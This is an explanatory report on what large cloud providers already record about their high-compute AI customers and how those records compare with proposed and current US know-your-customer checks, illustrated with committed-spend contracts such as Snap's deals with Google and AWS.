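# What large cloud providers already know about their biggest customers, and which due diligence questions it answers

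## Background: who rents computing at scale and what providers must check today

Cloud providers own data centers and rent the computers inside them to other businesses. A few of them, mainly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle, rent out the large groups of specialized chips that developers need to build advanced AI models. Since about 2023, researchers and US officials have proposed that these companies investigate who their biggest customers are, who owns those customers and what they plan to do with the chips.

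The providers already know those customers. A business that spends hundreds of millions of dollars with one supplier has signed contracts with it, satisfied the supplier's finance department and called its engineers when something broke. Providers have therefore already done some of the proposed investigation for reasons unrelated to AI policy, though how much they have done varies widely from one proposed check to the next.

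### How a company rents AI computing

The basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer rents servers, storage and network connections and runs its own software on them, while the provider owns and maintains the hardware. Access to a finished AI model is a different product, because the provider or a developer runs the model and the customer only sends it requests. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) leaves model access out of its proposals for overseeing providers. Because IaaS customers decide what the machines do, governments take an interest in the service, and providers do not automatically know what it is used for.

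Hyperscalers are the few companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, put the combined share of AWS, Microsoft and Google at about two-thirds of a world infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) market then worth roughly $180 billion. A single hyperscaler data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, wired into clusters so that many chips can work on one model at once. These data centers cost so much to build that most AI developers rent computing instead, or partner closely with a hyperscaler, as OpenAI did with Microsoft and Anthropic did with AWS and Google.

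A high-compute customer rents enough AI chips to train or run very large models, but there is no agreed threshold for how much is enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) defines large-scale computing as the amount that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a threshold in total arithmetic operations, which the government would adjust as training methods improved. The newest US rule sets its threshold at 12 million total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. TPP is the export-control measure of chip speed, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers.

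These metrics can give different results for the same customer, because TPP measures speed at a given moment and the other two measure work done over time. Someone who rents 700 H100s for two years stays under the TPP threshold but uses 16,800 chip-months of computing, more than the 15,000 that 3,000 chips provide in five months.

What a provider knows about a customer also depends on how the customer signed up. Anyone with an email address and a payment card can open a cloud account in minutes and pay list prices. Such a customer usually cannot start a thousand AI chips the same day, because providers cap what a new account can use and make the customer ask for more. A company that wants a large cluster talks to a salesperson and negotiates an enterprise account, often with a committed-spend contract, in which it agrees to spend a set sum over a set term in return for discounts. It may reserve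 chips months ahead, and it normally pays by invoice. The provider learns something about the customer at each of these steps, so its files on high-compute customers are probably much more detailed than its files on people who pay by card.

The exception is a company that buys through a reseller, a firm that buys cloud services and sells them to its own customers, often adding technical help or local billing. The provider's contract and invoice may then name the reseller, and the company using the chips may appear as little more than an account label.

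### The records this leaves behind

Heim and colleagues point out that providers collect customer data for billing, marketing, improving their services and meeting legal obligations. Six kinds of record are relevant to due diligence.

- The legal and sales departments keep the contract, because it fixes the price, the term and what each side owes the other. It names the legal entity that signed and usually binds the customer to the provider's rules on acceptable use.
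- The finance department keeps a credit file on customers who pay by invoice, because the provider is in effect lending them weeks of computing. The file may hold financial statements, a credit agency's report or, for a young company, evidence of its investors' money.
- The trade compliance department keeps the results of sanctions checks, because US law penalizes companies that deal with people and firms on the government's lists. A typical entry gives the name searched, the date and how staff resolved any apparent match.
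- The billing department keeps usage bills, because the customer pays for particular chips in a particular place by the hour. From the chip-hours, as Egan and Heim note, a provider can work out a customer's total number of operations.
- Account managers keep notes on meetings, planned projects and the people who make decisions, because they want to forecast the next sale and keep the customer from leaving. The notes are in the managers' own words, and nobody checks them against anything.
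- Support engineers keep tickets, because they need to follow a fault until somebody fixes it. A ticket about a crashed training run can reveal a good deal about the run, but only if the customer asked for help.

### Know-your-customer rules, from banks to data centers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers and verify their identities. Governments first imposed these rules on banks to hinder money laundering and, later, terrorist financing.

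In banking, customer due diligence means establishing a customer's name and address, finding out who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer (the beneficial owner), learning what the account is for, and monitoring whether the transactions fit that purpose. Enhanced due diligence adds further checks for customers who carry more risk, such as senior politicians or clients from countries with weak controls. The bank might ask where the money came from, require a senior manager's approval and review the account more often. Applied to computing, the idea is to use enhanced due diligence for a customer renting thousands of AI chips but not for one hosting a shop's website.

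The meaning of "enhanced" KYC has shifted a little from its use in banking. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, use it for an automated search of corporate filings and other public information. A chip exporter would use the search to find hidden links between a buyer and firms on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need special licenses. They rate its effectiveness as medium and see it as a way to screen buyers before a sale, but not as a substitute for ongoing monitoring, which is a large part of a bank's KYC work. Two proposals for enhanced checks may therefore involve rather different things.

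Egan and Heim's argument for customer checks in computing started from a gap in export controls. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim did not want a blanket ban on renting. Nobody can recall a chip once it has been exported, but a cloud provider can see how much computing each customer uses and cut off access at any time. They thought this made controls on cloud access more precise than controls on chip exports. They also made a domestic argument, that training the most capable models takes so much computing that only a few customers do it, so records on those few could give the government early warning of new and dangerous capabilities. Microsoft, itself a cloud provider, had already called for something similar.

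An older motive was cybersecurity. Allison and Triolo trace it to the SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020, in which hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks. Officials wanted to know which foreigners were renting American servers to mount attacks.

The same set of checks has to serve all these purposes, though each requires different facts. A hacker wants a few ordinary servers and will give a false name, so the useful check is on identity. A subsidiary of a Chinese company may give its real name but not disclose its parent, so the useful check is on ownership. A leading AI developer is usually well known, so the government learns almost nothing by verifying its name. The useful facts are how much it trains and what it is training.

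The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, raised an early objection to the cybersecurity case in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It noted that the government had first declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015 but, nearly a decade later, had published little about the exact threat or how checks on cloud customers would complement its other efforts. Without that evidence, ITIF argued, nobody could tell whether the benefits justified the cost. The objection is weaker against the export-control argument, because the gap was plain from the rules themselves.

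### The law in December 2026

Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that US cloud providers had no obligation to verify their customers' identity before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Providers did have to obey sanctions law, like any other American company, so they check customers' names against sanctions lists. They also had to obey export law when they shipped hardware abroad. Under long-standing guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, an exporter must ask questions when a sale raises a "red flag" and may not protect itself by avoiding the answers.

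BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A hyperscaler sending chips to its own data center in Malaysia had to consider where they might end up, but renting those chips to someone over the internet generally did not count as an export.

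Commerce tried to create a general duty to identify foreign customers. In January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required IaaS providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs and report foreigners who trained large AI models. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. Allison and Triolo reported that officials hoped to finish the rule before the end of that year, but they did not. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, lists the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as proposed and not finalized, based on a text collected in March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal since then.

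The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis, which consisted of two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 told Commerce to write rules on verifying foreign customers, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the reports on AI training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The national emergency behind the 2021 order is still in force because the president extended it in March 2026 through the notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Commerce could therefore probably still finish the rule's customer verification requirements, but the reporting requirements would need a new legal basis.

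Order 14110 only directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for providers, and a proposed rule is not binding, so the duty to perform them does not yet exist. The literature can give the impression that it does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for instance, states that the order imposed the checks.

Export law did change what providers must check. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required companies to get a license before sending advanced AI chips to certain data centers. A company needs the license if it knows the data center will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires data centers to investigate whether anyone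 in those places directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

The rule is so recent that in September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald were still writing about regulation of cloud access as something that might happen. BIS issued it in interim form and is taking comments until 19 January 2027 (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026), so the details may change. According to the rule's summary, the new control covers chips going to data centers overseas. For a customer renting chips in Virginia, little seems to have changed since 2023, when Egan and Heim described providers as screening for sanctions but having no general federal duty to verify who the customer is.

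### Why the starting point matters

The November rule is too new to have shaped the files that providers have built up over the years. Those files reflect business needs and older law, and any new duty adds to them.

A hyperscaler that invoices a large customer already has the customer's name, address and method of payment. If the government required providers to record these details, complying would take the hyperscaler little more than some database work, and officials would learn little that they could not already have obtained with a subpoena. A requirement to establish who is behind the investment fund that owns the customer would demand more. The provider would need trained staff, would have to ask awkward questions and might have to delay a sale, but this check could expose a front company.

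Published estimates broadly agree on what providers already know about their customers and what they don't. Allison and Triolo thought providers already collected basic account details and could see when a customer used large amounts of computing. They expected providers to need new procedures, and to depend on what the customer chose to report, to learn how a customer trains and tests its models or whether intruders have breached its systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that billing records and similar data cover the core indicators governments need, and that KYC adds owners, key personnel and stated purpose. Heim and colleagues are more hopeful about the technical side. They think a provider could probably use data it can already access to tell whether a customer is training a large model and to estimate how much computing the job used. But they concede that, without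 access to the customer's own code and data, a provider could not currently learn what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

Each provider also has records only on its own customers. A company that splits its work among three hyperscalers may look unremarkable to each, and better record-keeping at any one of them would not change that.

A provider may also hold information it has not checked. A customer's address can appear in the contract, the credit file and the billing system and still be false in all three if each department copied it from the same form.

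## The checks that have been proposed, merged into one list

Whether a provider's existing records are good enough depends on what someone wants to establish with them. Five documents from 2023 to 2026 set out facts that a provider, or a company selling chips to one, should find out about its customers.

Egan and Heim drew up their list in 2023 by adapting the duties of American banks, and they called its entries possible requirements that still needed testing with the industry. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the customer identification program, which Commerce has never finished. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models with a section on companies that operate computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, so the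 veto is weak evidence against the customer checks. In May 2025 Commerce published guidance on signs that a buyer might divert AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its remote-access rule in November 2026, and it is the only one of the five that directly binds a data center operator today.

### Which customers trigger the checks

Egan and Heim wanted in-depth checks only on customers working at the frontier. They suggested setting the initial threshold at the number of operations used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have covered a handful of models at the time. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so they expected any customer over the threshold to be able to handle the burden of the checks. The provider would begin its checks before the customer reached the threshold. Many contracts state how much computing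 the customer is buying, and where purchases build up over time, the provider would track the total.

The January 2024 proposal would have required US providers to verify every foreign customer, even one renting a single server. Size mattered only for the separate reports on AI training, which covered large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce would have set the technical definition of such models and updated it as the technology changed. A provider could have applied for an exemption from the identification program by showing that it followed good security practices to prevent abuse.

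SB 1047 would have applied to operators of clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. Operators' duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", initially one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. A cluster of the minimum size, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of that speed.

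The California bill and Egan and Heim's scheme both treated American and foreign customers alike, so either would have required a provider to investigate OpenAI or Anthropic. The 2024 Commerce proposal would only have required the provider to establish that they were American.

Commerce wrote its May 2025 guidance for companies that export chips, so it mostly covers checks on the data center buying the chips, not on the data center's tenants. A policy statement from the same day also covers tenants. It warns that an exporter may need a license if it knows that a foreign cloud provider will use the chips to train models for companies from China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

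### The 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule drops the condition about weapons and intelligence. Above its threshold of 12 million TPP, the license requirement depends on whether the data center's customers, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case.

Exporters already knew the headquarters test. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told them to keep seeking licenses for chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places. The new rule applies the same test to companies that only rent the chips. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with controls on physical shipments.

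The rule's license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It therefore seems not to cover chips that a provider buys and installs in the United States, even though the preamble describes the control as covering data centers "wherever located", which looks broader than the rule's summary.

Measuring a customer against the threshold is hard because the provider must decide which data centers and which customers to count. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the 12 million TPP can be at one data center or spread over "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A hyperscaler's data centers in one region may well fit that description. The total could also be for one customer or for all the relevant customers together.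 Morrison Foerster describes computing supplied to "companies", while *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes computing supplied to "an entity". If the total for all customers counts, two subsidiaries of unrelated Chinese groups using 7 million TPP each would put a data center over the threshold, though neither would do so alone. A cautious provider will therefore count all the relevant customers together.

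The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If an overseas data center later starts serving such customers above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a license. A data center that was already serving them before the rule came out has 90 days from 19 November 2026, or until 17 February 2027, to get one. If it continues without a license after that, it may "face future export restrictions".

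The only exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online retailer or social media company uses to choose what to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A large Chinese retailer could therefore rent well over 12 million TPP abroad to rank products without triggering the requirement, but the provider would need to know that the retailer was using the chips for that purpose.

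The rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out what its summary calls "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners. The summary doesn't list any steps to follow or documents to collect. The rule also amends Part 762 of the export regulations, which covers recordkeeping, but that may only be cleanup after the AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 licensing scheme that the new rule formally rescinds. Section 744.24, which contains the control, may prescribe steps or records, so a provider should read it before treating any set of checks as sufficient.

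Much of the pressure on companies to check their customers comes from the legal meaning of "knowledge". Under export law, a company has knowledge of a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials may infer that awareness if the company willfully avoids finding out. A data center operator that never asks who owns its largest tenant would therefore struggle to claim ignorance. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the general expectation as risk-based compliance and due diligence, which leaves each company to judge how far to go.

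### The twelve items

The five sources divide up their checks differently. Egan and Heim list many data fields, SB 1047 had a few broad duties, and the 2026 rule has a licensing test from which a provider must work out what to check. The list below combines the checks and groups them by the fact the provider needs to establish.

1. Legal identity is the company's registered name, legal form, address and registration or tax number. Egan and Heim add proof of incorporation and the company's basic governing documents, such as its articles of association. The 2024 proposal and SB 1047 settled for less on the company itself but wanted an email address and telephone number. The 2025 guidance adds the date of incorporation, because a buyer founded after October 2022, when the chip controls on China began, may exist to get around them.

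2. Directors and managers are the people who run the customer. Egan and Heim want a list of board members and senior managers. For key personnel they also want aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. They would treat it as a sign of risk if a director currently had a post at a research institution in a country of concern.

3. Beneficial owners and ultimate parent are two facts that often get run together. Egan and Heim borrow the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner as a person who has substantial control of a company or at least 25 percent of it, and the 2024 proposal used much the same test. The ultimate parent is a company. A startup whose Chinese founder personally holds 40 percent of the shares has a beneficial owner but no parent. A subsidiary of a widely held stock-market company has a parent and may have no 25 percent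 owner at all. The 2026 rule needs the parent's headquarters for its licensing test, and its due diligence language extends to indirect ownership and control.

4. Source of funds can mean how the customer pays or where it got the money. The 2024 proposal and SB 1047 covered the means and source of payment, such as the bank, card or cryptocurrency wallet. Egan and Heim are interested in the customer's capital. If its origin is unclear, they suggest, the government might make the customer explain or lose access.

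5. Sanctions and export-list status is whether the customer or its owners appear on a government list. Egan and Heim name the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons and Commerce's Entity List. They would also flag customers from countries that the Financial Action Task Force, the international body for money-laundering standards, classes as high-risk. In August 2023 those were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

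6. Where users are means the places from which people log in and send data. The 2024 proposal would have had providers record the location from which a foreign customer used the service, along with the internet (IP) addresses and the time of each access, and SB 1047 had a similar duty to keep IP addresses. Egan and Heim add large data flows to or from a country of concern. For the 2026 rule headquarters decide the matter, so a Chinese company's engineer counts when logging in from Singapore, while an American company's employee visiting Shanghai does not.

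7. Amount of compute is how much the customer rents, measured as chip speed or as total operations. It sets off the other checks in most of the sources. Egan and Heim also want a provider to notice when a customer buys more than its stated project should need, or asks for far more than today's leading models take.

8. Stated purpose is the customer's own account of what the computing is for. SB 1047 used the phrase "business purpose", and Egan and Heim want a high-level overview. They concede that providers can collect such statements but will find them difficult to verify.

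9. Kind of workload is what the chips are really doing, for instance training a new model, running a finished one for the public or ranking products for a retailer. It is a separate item because a customer can state one purpose and pursue another. Egan and Heim would have the provider look for the mismatch, such as usage that resembles training on an account opened for deployment. SB 1047 would have required an assessment of whether the customer intended to train a covered model.

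10. Sublessees and other end users are people who use the computing without having a contract with the provider. Egan and Heim would investigate them "where relevant". The 2024 proposal went further and would have made providers ensure that foreign resellers verified their own foreign customers. The 2026 rule applies to computing supplied directly or indirectly, so renting to a Singaporean reseller does not end a provider's inquiry if the reseller's customers are Chinese.

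11. Compute rented elsewhere is what the same customer buys from other providers. Banks met the equivalent problem when they had to report cash transactions above $10,000 and some people began splitting their money into smaller amounts, which the law calls structuring. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch AI developers who split a project in the same way, although antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

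12. Safety and security practices are how the customer tests its models and protects them from theft. Egan and Heim would have providers confirm these only if the government made the AI companies' voluntary commitments of 2023 mandatory. Under the 2024 proposal, a report on a large training run would have included the customer's cybersecurity practices. SB 1047 put safety duties on the developer and did not make the cluster operator check them.

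In the table, "implied" means that a provider could hardly meet a source's other requirements without knowing the fact, and a dash means that the source does not clearly require it. "Training reports" marks facts that the 2024 proposal required only for large AI training runs by foreign customers.

| Item | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Bureau of Industry and Security proposal, 2024 | SB 1047, 2024 | Commerce guidance, 2025 | Bureau of Industry and Security rule, 2026 |
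|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| 2. Directors and managers | Yes | Only those with substantial control | — | — | — |
| 3. Beneficial owners and ultimate parent | Owners | Owners | — | Parent | Parent, and other ownership or control |
| 4. Source of funds | Capital | Payment | Payment | — | — |
| 5. Sanctions and export-list status | Yes | — | — | Implied | — |
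| 6. Where users are | Yes | Yes | IP addresses | — | — |
| 7. Amount of compute | Yes | Training reports | Yes | — | Yes |
| 8. Stated purpose | Yes | — | Yes | Yes | Implied for the recommender exception |
| 9. Kind of workload | Yes | Training reports | Yes | Training for certain foreign companies | Only for the recommender exception |
| 10. Sublessees and other end users | Yes | Resellers' customers | — | Yes | Yes |
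| 11. Compute rented elsewhere | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| 12. Safety and security practices | If made mandatory | Training reports | — | — | — |

Egan and Heim's column has an entry for every item, so the merged list is close to their list with the fields regrouped. It is a demanding standard because they were collecting options for a government to choose from, and no government has adopted all of them. A provider could fail several items and still comply with every law now in force.

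The dashes for sanctions and export lists matter less than they seem to, because US companies already had to avoid dealing with sanctioned parties and drafters had little reason to repeat the requirement. The dashes for compute rented elsewhere are more serious. A customer can easily stay under a threshold that applies to each provider separately by renting from several, and only Egan and Heim offer a way to add up those rentals. The 2026 rule counts linked data centers together, but only if they already work as one system, so it would not combine a customer's unrelated accounts at AWS and Oracle.

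The three "training reports" entries have the weakest legal footing, because President Trump has revoked the order they were based on. Without them, the 2024 proposal covers only who foreign customers are, how they pay and where they connect from. That information would help an investigator trace a hacker but would reveal little about a customer's AI work.

### Four marks for the records

Egan and Heim thought that information on identity and beneficial owners would be "readily attainable", because companies already have it on hand for their banks. That is a good reason to think a customer could provide the information, but it doesn't show that the cloud provider already has it. How much work a new rule would create depends on that difference, so the list uses four marks to distinguish these situations.

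- "Held and checked" means that the provider has the fact and has compared it with something the customer does not control, such as a company register or a government list. The provider's own measurements also qualify. A customer cannot alter the meter that counts its chip-hours.
- "Held but unchecked" means that the provider has the fact only on the word of the customer or a reseller. Repetition across several departments' files does not improve the mark.
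- "Can be worked out" means that no record states the fact, but the provider's staff could derive it from records they already hold without asking anyone. Total operations calculated from billed chip-hours are an example.
- "Missing" means that the provider would have to ask the customer, search a public source or buy the information.

The last definition is deliberately strict. It covers any fact that the provider's ordinary business did not supply and that somebody would have to obtain, regardless of the effort involved. Some of these facts take five minutes to find in a public register, others would take an investigator months, and even the customer may not know a few of them.

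Each mark applies to the specific fact that a source requires, not to a document whose title suggests it contains that fact. For example, a contract clause that forbids subletting does not show whether the customer sublets. An item that covers several facts may need several marks. Ownership often does, because a provider can know the parent company without knowing which people own it. The marks describe records, not whether the law or the contract allows a provider to use them, for instance to use a support ticket for a compliance check.

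"Can be worked out" is the easiest mark to give too generously, because almost any fact looks derivable if you imagine a clever analyst with access to every database. A fact should get this mark only if staff could derive it by a method they can describe, with an error small enough for the purpose. An estimate accurate to within a factor of two is good enough for a customer at a tenth of a threshold, but not for one just below it.

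### How often the record is refreshed

Checked facts also go out of date. Companies change owners, move headquarters and switch from running models to training them, so a record that a provider checked carefully in 2023 may no longer be accurate. Each item therefore also needs to state how often the provider updates the record and when it last did so.

A provider can refresh what it knows continuously, as with usage meters, or on a schedule, as with an annual credit review. It can also wait for an event such as a contract renewal or a request for more chips. Providers record some facts once, when the customer signs up, and never look at them again.

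The proposals differ on how often providers should check their customers. Egan and Heim want continuous monitoring of computing use, plus a new review when a customer's contract or pattern of use changes. The 2024 proposal covered maintaining existing accounts as well as opening new ones, and would have required providers to certify their identification programs to Commerce every year. SB 1047 was the strictest about timing. If a customer repeatedly used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to validate the customer's information and reassess its intentions before each use. The summary of the 2026 rule has no comparable timetable, but a change of use can create a need for a license, so a provider that checks a tenant's ownership only at signing is taking a risk.

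SB 1047 would have required operators to keep records of their checks for seven years, and the 2024 proposal would have required two years after an account closed or was last used. Keeping records longer helps an investigator reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't keep the information up to date.

### Marking one item

Legal identity is a simple first item. Suppose a British AI company signs a three-year contract with a hyperscaler in March 2025 and asks to pay by invoice. The company enters its name, company number and address in the provider's form, and the sales department copies them into the contract. At that stage the provider holds all three facts but has not checked them.

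The finance department then buys a report from a credit agency, which takes its basic data from Companies House, the UK's company register. The report shows a company with the same name and number. Companies House issued the number, so the provider now has good evidence that the company exists, and the name and number become held and checked. If the address matches the registered office, the provider has confirmed only that the company gave Companies House the same address. That address may be an accountant's office where none of the company's staff work, so the address of its actual premises is still unchecked.

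Egan and Heim's version of the item includes the articles of association. A cloud provider has no ordinary reason to collect these, so its records won't normally include them, although anyone can download them free from Companies House. This one item therefore gets three different marks, and a provider that only ticked "identity: yes" would not record the differences between them.

Suppose finance runs a new credit report only when a customer wants a higher credit limit, and this customer never asks for one. The entry for the name and number should read "held and checked, March 2025, refreshed on credit review". By December 2026, the check will be 21 months old. If the company has since moved its AI business into a new subsidiary and left the cloud account in the old name, the provider's file will still describe a real company with a valid number, but a different company will be using the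 chips.

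## Contracts and credit files: who signed, what was promised and who pays

In the example of the British AI company, the provider had only the customer's account of itself until the provider's finance department bought a credit report. The contract and the credit file are also the main places to find out who manages a customer and where its money comes from. Contracts are easier to study because companies that sell shares to the American public must publish agreements their business depends on. Snap, Lyft and Pinterest have disclosed cloud deals this way. Providers keep credit files private, so the best public evidence about them is what providers ask customers to submit.

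### How a committed-spend contract works

After a customer signs a committed-spend contract, the provider subtracts the customer's cloud charges from the promised sum, a process known as drawdown. If the customer has spent less than it promised by the deadline, it pays the difference.

Microsoft calls its version a Microsoft Azure Consumption Commitment, or MACC. Some of these contracts have milestones, which are interim spending targets. If a customer has to spend $20 million by the end of its first year and spends only $15 million, Microsoft charges it the missing $5 million and turns the payment into credit that the customer can use on Azure later. Purchases made with that credit don't count toward the commitment, because the payment already did.

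For each spending commitment, Microsoft stores the amount, the start and end dates, the status and an identification number. These details show what the customer owes but little about its project. The amount is only a loose guide to how much computing the customer wants, because eligible software bought through Azure's online marketplace also counts toward the commitment at its full pretax price, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about using your MACC in marketplace*. A customer with a $100 million commitment may therefore spend much less than that on computing.

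AWS negotiates its large discounts privately, and the terms mostly become public through resellers, government catalogs and customers' filings. AWS (2022) offered British public bodies free enterprise support if they paid at least $2 million a year up front for 12, 24 or 36 months. The discount applied only to AWS accounts the buyer had enrolled.

Some customers promise their spending to a reseller rather than to the cloud provider. Under one version of the *AWS Private Pricing Addendum* that the reseller DoiT publishes for its customers, a customer that uses less than it committed to owes DoiT the "Commitment Shortfall". AWS may then know how much DoiT has promised to spend, but not how much of that depends on each customer.

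Customers' filings show how large their commitments get. Fortune (2017) reported the terms of Snap's agreement with AWS, and CIO Dive reported those of Lyft's 2019 agreement. Lyft describes its current deal in the note *Commitments and Contingencies* in its 2025 accounts. CRN's *Pinterest Reveals Six-Year, $750M AWS Cloud Deal In IPO Filing* covers Pinterest's first large deal, and Amazon announced a much bigger one in June 2026. The table also includes Snap's contract with Google.

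| Customer and provider | Total commitment | Term | Minimum per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap and Google | $2 billion | Five years from 2017 | $400 million |
| Snap and AWS | $1 billion | 2017 to 2021 | $50 million, rising to $350 million |
| Pinterest and AWS, first deal | $750 million | Six years | — |
| Lyft and AWS, 2019 | $300 million | 2019 to 2021 | $80 million |
| Lyft and AWS, current | $562.5 million | 2026 to 2030 | $100 million |
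| Pinterest and AWS, 2026 | About $4 billion | Through 2031 | — |

The yearly minimums work as a forecast that the customer has backed with money. Snap's minimum at AWS rose from $50 million in 2017 to $350 million in 2021, so AWS knew in February 2017 that Snap expected its use to grow about sevenfold, or was at least willing to pay as if it would. This is better evidence than a remark in a sales meeting, but it shows only a lower limit, because customers can usually spend more than they promised.

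### Snap's contract with Google

Snap, the maker of Snapchat, signed with Google on 30 January 2017, while preparing to go public. Google's *Order Form* and the accompanying license agreement and pricing exhibit show what Google wrote down about a customer that had promised it $2 billion.

The form gives the company's full legal name, Snap Inc., and a street address in Venice, California. It lists Andrew Vollero as the corporate contact, Jerry Hunter as the technical contact, and a mailbox for invoices. The telephone fields contain only "na", though they are marked as required. Google asked only customers outside the United States for a tax number, and the form had no field for a registration number, a founding date or the state of incorporation. American companies register with individual states, and companies in different states can share a name, so the details on the form identified Snap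 less precisely than a company number identifies a British firm. This hardly mattered for a famous company about to list its shares, though it could for an unknown startup.

Tim Sehn, Snap's senior vice president of engineering, signed for the company. By signing, each side declared that it had full authority to make the deal. The published documents do not mention a board resolution or any other proof of Sehn's authority. Google had little reason to ask for proof, since American courts generally hold a company to a deal if the other side reasonably believed the signatory could make it. AWS has relied on a similar assurance in its standard online agreement, where anyone who clicks "I Accept" for a company vouches for their authority to do so.

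Google therefore had the names of three people at Snap from the form, but no list of the company's directors. It also did not ask on the form for anyone's nationality or date of birth, which Egan and Heim's version of the check would require.

Much of the license agreement consists of promises. Snap promised to obey US export controls and sanctions, and accepted responsibility for the accuracy of the information it gave when it created its account. If a promise like this is false, Google can make a claim against Snap, but it learns nothing about Snap from the promise itself. In a standard clause near the end, both sides agree that they did not rely on any statement outside the agreement. If Snap's staff had described a project in a sales meeting, Google could not have held the company to that description. A provider that wants to hold a customer to its stated purpose has to write that purpose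 into the contract.

Snap could also let its affiliates use the services under its account. The contract defines an affiliate as any company that Snap controls, that controls Snap, or that has the same controlling owner, where control means more than 50 percent of the votes or equity. Google added the affiliates' usage to Snap's bill and treated their actions as Snap's own. But Snap did not have to list its affiliates, so Google could have known exactly how much computing the account used without knowing which company in the group was using it.

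AWS seems to handle this differently. Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that advises customers on AWS contracts, says AWS's private pricing addendum ties the discount to particular accounts according to who opened them. If a customer buys another company, the new subsidiary's accounts do not automatically get the discount. The customer then has a financial reason to tell AWS about the acquisition, which may work better than a contractual duty to report it.

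Google's contract required Snap to tell Google in writing within 30 days if control of Snap changed hands. An investor could have bought 49 percent of the company without triggering the clause, and the contract exempted internal reorganizations and Snap's own stock-market listing. A new majority owner would have become an affiliate immediately, so Snap could have let that owner use the account for up to a month before it had to tell Google about the purchase.

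Google learned more from the pricing exhibit, because Snap had to commit money to what it said there. Snap owed at least $400 million in each 12-month period but could defer up to 15 percent of that amount to the next period. If Snap had used only $300 million of services in the first year, it could have deferred $60 million, raising the next year's minimum to $460 million, and Google would have invoiced it for the remaining $40 million.

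Six weeks before each planning month, Snap also had to give Google a three-month forecast of the machine-hours it would need, broken down by region and machine type. It had to warn Google before any large reduction. Google could compare the forecasts with its own meters, so it would have noticed if Snap kept getting them wrong.

### What the redactions hide

Snap withheld parts of the 2017 contract from the public copy and marked each gap with an asterisk. The missing parts include the discounts, the number of days Snap had to pay and the interest on late payments. According to a later pricing addendum between Snap and Google, such gaps exist because the hidden terms are not material and publishing them would cause competitive harm.

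Most of these gaps concern price and would not help anyone identify a customer, but a few could matter more. One payment clause is missing along with its title. Snap also hid two restrictions Google placed on how the services could be used, and part of the clause on changes of control. Google may therefore have had rights to information about Snap that do not appear in the public copy.

Other companies withhold more, including one customer whose 2021 filing on the same form also left out its account email address, customer number, level of technical support and the name of its Google account manager. Outsiders who rely on filings will therefore tend to underestimate how much the provider recorded.

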